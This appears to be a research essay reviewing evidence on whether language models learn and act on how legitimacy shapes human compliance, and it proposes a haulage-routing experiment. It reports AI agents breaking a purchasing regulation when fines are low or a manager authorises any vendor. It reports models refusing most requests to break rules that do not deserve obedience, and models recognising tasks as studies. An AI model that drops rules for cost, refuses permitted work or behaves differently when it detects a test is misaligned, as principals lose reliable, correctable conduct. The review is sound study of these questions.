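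Wang concludes that the name triggers a single assumption about the country, and that details about the person don't change it. On this view, a model gives a simulated taxi driver and a simulated judge in Athens much the same opinion of the police because both are Greek. Wang acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether the assumption comes from survey results or from national stereotypes.

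This is harder to settle with the World Values Survey, because its questions and results have been online for years. A model could place Iran accurately because it learned the published figures, even if it learned nothing from how Iranians write about authority. Wightman and colleagues chose the European survey partly for this reason.

A model that has learned accurate national averages is still useful to someone who wants them, wherever it learned them. The crude assumptions may also be partly a weakness of small models, since the larger ones that Daryani and colleagues tested mostly kept countries about as far apart on the map as they really are.

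More information about individuals also helps, if it is the right kind. Wang cites Park and colleagues (2024), who gave models people's own interviews or survey answers instead of a list of characteristics. The models predicted those people's answers 82% to 86% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A model given only the facts that a man is 40, married and lives in Accra has little basis for predicting whether he would report a burglary. It would have more if it also had his account of a time he called the police and nobody came.

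## Do language models reproduce the effect of legitimacy on compliance?

A language model could correctly predict that people obey a fair building inspector more readily than a rude one, yet treat both inspectors alike when it fills in a builder's forms itself. Its prediction and its conduct can differ because the prediction depends on what it has learned about people, while its conduct depends on how its training makes it respond to instructions.

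*Automated Social Science* (2024) reports four experiments on simulated people, all played by a language model. The researchers also asked a model to predict the results, and on average it predicted effects 13.2 times larger than those that occurred. A model can therefore be bad at predicting how people will act even when a model is playing those people.

### Predicting experiments on people

Models often predict the direction of an effect correctly. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested this on 276 field experiments from the economics literature and reported 78% accuracy. Predictions were harder for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, which are closer to legitimacy than most of economics. *Simulating Public Opinion*, which seems to describe the same project with 319 experiments, also reports lower accuracy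 for non-Western settings. Some of the published results may have been in the training text, in which case the models could have recalled them instead of predicting them.

Language models do worse at reproducing results in which one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* summarises work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and it distorted the sizes of effects. Fairness increasing cooperation would be a main effect, and a larger increase in Chicago than in Accra would be an interaction. Differences between countries in the effect of fairness are therefore the kind of result that GPT-4 more often got wrong.

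The widest test outside the West concerns climate change. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) simulated 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment that tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action. The three models used, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, are small and now old.

The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, with typical errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their predictions of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the regressions' error. An error that large could make a message that raised support for a policy by 3 points appear to lower it.

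The models also exaggerated the link between attitudes and action. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt included instructions to reason from a theory linking values, beliefs and norms. A model that made the same mistake about the police would predict that people who see them as legitimate are far more law-abiding than they are.

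Accuracy varied by country, but the differences did not simply divide Western from non-Western countries. For GPT-4o-mini, China was among the ten countries with the smallest errors in both individual answers and effects, and Morocco was among the ten with the largest. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that predictions were better for richer countries with more internet users. But those were predictions of opinion levels, and Li and Ji found that a model can get these right without getting the effects right.

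Training language models on people's responses can make the models' responses more like people's. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models further on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. This improved the best model's match with the spread of real responses by 36% in studies outside the training data.

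Binz and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, did something similar with Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. The resulting model predicts the decisions of participants whose data they held back from training. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, Centaur's developers treat such success as a sign that the model's workings resemble human thought. Even if they are right, Centaur learned from records of human choices, so its success isn't evidence that an ordinary model learns the same from novels and web pages.

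### Models that play citizens

Researchers can also ask a model to play someone who must decide whether to obey. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) repeated Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which a scientist with no power to punish orders people to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. The model may have been repeating what it had learned about Milgram's experiment, so the researchers also tried a different scenario. The researchers didn't compare a fair scientist with an unfair one.

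In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models play 10,000 people who faced chances to commit theft, assault or an offence involving prostitution. They varied how severe each person thought the punishment would be, from none to many years in prison. Crime fell as the expected punishment rose, and nobody in the simulation broke the law once serious consequences seemed likely. This suggests that the model exaggerated deterrence, since people still steal in countries with long prison sentences.

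The simulations also made developing countries look violent. With Llama 3.3, one of the two models, 36% and 41% of simulated people in two developing countries attacked someone in a bar, compared with 12% and 7% in two developed countries. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' higher crime rates for developing countries reflect crimes that official statistics miss. Under-reporting can hardly explain a figure of 41%, and a stereotype in the model seems at least as likely an explanation.

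In another of their simulations, three workers could sue a company that exploited them. When the courts were corrupt, with a 70% chance that a ruling for the workers would be reversed, the workers filed an average of 3.66 lawsuits in four simulated months, compared with 7 when the courts were honest. This difference can't separate the normative account from the instrumental one. Both predict fewer lawsuits, because a corrupt court is less legitimate and also less likely to get workers their wages.

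### Rules, fines and unfair authorities

No published experiment appears to have varied an authority's fairness and effectiveness separately and recorded whether a model obeyed. The closest experiments studied fines, rules that don't deserve obedience, and unreasonable managers.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set out to compare legitimacy with deterrence. They had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a printer toner supplier. A state environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so obeying cost an extra $2,400.

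The researchers worded the regulation as a command, a neutral statement or an option, and combined each wording with no fine or one of three fines. The small fine was $2,400, and an audit was unlikely. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, the expected cost of breaking the rule was 0.2 × $2,400 = $480, much less than the saving. The large fine was $7,200, and an audit was likely. If "likely" means an 80% chance, the expected cost was 0.8 × $7,200 = $5,760.

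The table gives the percentage of runs in which six of the models chose a certified supplier.

| Wording and fine | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM 4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command, no fine | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Command, small fine | 100 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 34 | 62 |
| Neutral statement, no fine | 96 | 100 | 71 | 60 | 40 | 19 |
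| Optional, large fine | 100 | 100 | 79 | 68 | 18 | 27 |

Gemini obeyed the command every time when there was no fine, about a third of the time with the small fine, and every time with the large one. Fines sometimes reduce people's compliance too. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study of daycare centres in which parents collected their children late more often after a fine was introduced, because they treated it as a price.

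The researchers interpret the steadiness of models such as Qwen as obedience from legitimacy. This is doubtful, because the wording of a rule is different from the legitimacy of the authority behind it. Wording a rule as a command also makes its demands clearer. A model may follow every rule in its instructions because its developers trained it to follow instructions, which is closer to what Bottoms calls habit. The researchers never described the state as fair or unfair, so the experiment can't show whether fairness would have made a difference.

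It does show how easily models can be led to obey a closer authority instead of the state. When the instructions said that a manager had authorised staff to use any vendor, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) varied whether the authority was legitimate. They gave 18 versions of current models 1,290 invented requests for help breaking a rule. Some rules were just. In other cases, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was bad, officials applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason to break it.

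The models helped with 4.2% of requests to break just rules and 32.9% of requests to break the rules of an illegitimate authority, such as one that had seized power. They helped in somewhere between 22.7% and 32.9% of cases where officials applied a sound rule unfairly, for example by enforcing it selectively or denying appeals. This result is the most relevant to procedural justice, and it suggests that models support an authority less when it behaves unfairly.

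Still, the requests were separate stories rather than versions of one story that differed only in fairness, so other differences may explain part of the gap. The models were also advising someone else on whether to disobey, and a model that tells a tenant how to get round an unfair landlord might itself follow the landlord's instructions if it were deployed as his assistant.

The effect was also limited. The models failed to help with about three quarters of the requests to break rules that didn't deserve obedience, and with 60% even of those that required no dangerous knowledge. In more than half of these refusals, the models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience. Grok 4 helped far more often (58%), but it also helped with a third of the requests to break rules that were just.

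*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, Hall and Nguyen, 2026) tested how models react to their treatment. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarised a document for a manager. The manager accepted half the work quickly with clear feedback, and rejected the other half five or six times without explanation, although it was adequate. The researchers also varied the manager's tone, the fairness of the pay and whether models faced shutdown for poor work.

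After a manager repeatedly rejected their work without explanation, the models rated the legitimacy of the social and economic system lower, by about 2% to 5% of the scale. The manager's tone and the pay made no large difference. Such rejection is unfair in Tyler's sense because it denies the worker reasons and a voice, but it also meant more work. A rude tone is also unfair but adds no work, so its small effect makes the workload at least as plausible an explanation as the unfairness. The researchers recorded only what the models said afterwards, not whether they obeyed the manager less.

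How models respond to an authority that can punish also seems to depend on their training. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which models could join either a group that punished members who took without contributing or a group without punishment. Models tuned for reasoning consistently chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated.

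### From people to models in four steps

Someone might argue that if legitimacy leads people to comply in many different societies, a model that learns from human text should behave the same way. This argument needs four things to be true:

1. Legitimacy makes people more likely to comply.
2. Human text shows that it does.
3. Later training preserves what the model learned from the text.
4. What the model learned governs its own actions as well as its descriptions of people.

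If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%. (Models could also acquire the effect in another way, for instance if developers rewarded it directly.)

Among people, the association between legitimacy and compliance is widespread, but most of the evidence comes from surveys, and the roadside experiments didn't measure later lawbreaking.

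Text surely shows the effect in some form, since novels, court reports and online complaints contain many people who defy an official after he humiliates them. Models have successfully predicted the results of experiments, which suggests that they learn many such regularities. But writers have more reason to describe a dramatic act of defiance than a driver who pays a parking fine without thinking about it. That could be one reason Li and Ji's models tied action too closely to attitudes. A model may also have learned the effect from summaries of Tyler's theory rather than from accounts of how people behave.

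The evidence on whether later training preserves the effect is mixed. The twelve purchasing assistants presumably learned from much of the same text, yet their overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. Developers' descriptions of their later training didn't predict which models would comply. In *Blind Refusal*, many models discussed the flaws in a rule and then declined to help break it, as one would expect if safety training had overridden something they learned earlier. The models still helped more often when an authority was illegitimate, so training hadn't removed all sensitivity to legitimacy.

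The claim that such learning governs action has the weakest support. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for it. The researchers identified a pattern in models' internal activity that corresponds to an authoritative source, then artificially added it while the models answered questions that mentioned no source. In four of five model families, this made the models switch to wrong answers more often than two control treatments did. In one model, it changed 59% of the answers. What a model has learned about authority can therefore directly change its output, although believing an expert's facts is different from obeying a regulator.

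Other results suggest that models respond to authority differently from people. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), telling a model that its partner had a PhD and 18 years of experience was less effective than telling the model that it was a junior trainee who should give the partner's judgment significant weight. The researchers infer that models respond more to explicit statements of authority than to the social cues people use to judge status. If models largely ignore such cues, including an officer's courtesy, that would also explain why the manager's tone made so little difference to the overworked models.

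Models also don't reliably act as people do in situations that researchers have described many times. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models on standard economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People offer 40% on average, and only one model matched this. None matched what people give when the other player can't refuse. The human results appear in many articles and textbooks, so the models were very probably trained on them.

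*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) addresses authority more directly. Human auditors tend to give way to a superior's instructions, and career incentives move them towards the client's position. The study's model agents differed from them in both respects. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that models adjusted their choices towards a partner's but, unlike people, showed no detectable reciprocity. If people obey a considerate officer partly to repay the courtesy, models may lack that part of the effect.

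### What could a model learn from differences between countries?

Differences between countries could weaken the argument, because a model would learn from inconsistent evidence. Suppose fairness has an effect of 0.5 on cooperation in 80% of the relevant text and 0.1 in the rest. A model that learned only the average would predict an effect of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 everywhere. This would be nearly right for the places that produce most of the text, but about four times too high for the others.

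But a model that learned only the average effect would make errors in both kinds of place. Because training rewards better predictions, it could push the model towards a conditional rule, for example that fairness matters more where people can count on the police to come. A model with such a rule would have learned more about legitimacy than one that predicts the same effect everywhere, and it could apply the rule to a town that no training text mentions.

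There is some reason to doubt that models learn such rules well. GPT-4 reproduced fewer than half the interaction effects in psychology experiments. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found that, after adjusting for income, health and other characteristics, actual differences in life satisfaction between other countries and the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0. Four models predicted differences between −0.5 and +0.5 for most countries. Newer models may distinguish between countries better, as they did on the map of cultural values, but nobody has shown that they also capture how countries differ in what makes people obey.

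A rule about when fairness matters more or less to people would also leave a model's own conduct uncertain. Fairness may matter less to a shopkeeper in Accra because he needs protection from burglars. An AI agent that buys toner has no shop to protect, so it isn't obvious how the rule would apply to it.

### A test with fairness, effectiveness and country

Suppose an AI agent plans routes for a haulage company. The road agency has ordered heavy lorries off an old bridge, which adds 40 minutes to a journey. It also asks companies to report potholes, though they don't have to. Following the order would be compliance, and reporting a pothole would be cooperation.

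Researchers would give the agent a background note about the agency. In half the versions, the agency listens to objections, explains its decisions and treats large and small companies alike, and in the other half it does none of these. The note would also independently vary whether the agency repairs roads within days or only after many months. It would place the company in the United States, Ghana or Pakistan, or name no country, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 versions.

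The researchers should state in every version that the agency doesn't check who uses the bridge and imposes no fines. Otherwise an effective agency might seem better at catching offenders, and the researchers could mistake deterrence for appreciation of good roads. They would also ask the same model, in separate conversations, to predict what a human dispatcher would do in each version.

| Hypothesis | The agent's conduct | Its predictions about people |
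|---|---|---|
| The model learned one general effect of fairness | It obeys and helps the fair agency more, by about the same amount in every country | People do the same |
| The model learned a conditional rule | Fairness matters more in the American versions, and good roads matter more in the Ghanaian and Pakistani ones | People show the same differences |
| Conflicting evidence blurred the effect | Fairness makes little difference anywhere | Fairness makes little difference anywhere |
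| The model learned about people but doesn't act on it | Neither fairness nor good roads make much difference | Fairness, good roads or both make a difference |

If the agent showed different patterns for the United States and Ghana, it might have learned how people's circumstances affect what they want from an authority, or only a stereotype about Ghanaians. The researchers could test this by adding an invented country and describing its public services as reliable or unreliable. An agent that had learned about circumstances should respond to the description, while one that relied on national stereotypes would have none for that country.

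The test would need many runs. Suppose the agent obeys the fair agency 80% of the time and the unfair one 50% of the time in the United States, but 65% and 55% in Ghana. Fairness then adds 30 points in the United States and 10 in Ghana, a difference of 20 points. The margin of error on that difference would be about 37 points with 25 runs of each version, the number Okamoto and colleagues used, and about 9 points with 400. The runs should also use many different wordings of the note, since small changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers. The details about the agency should appear in the middle of ordinary work, because Imas, Hall and Nguyen found clear signs in some of their models' writing that the models had identified the task as a study.
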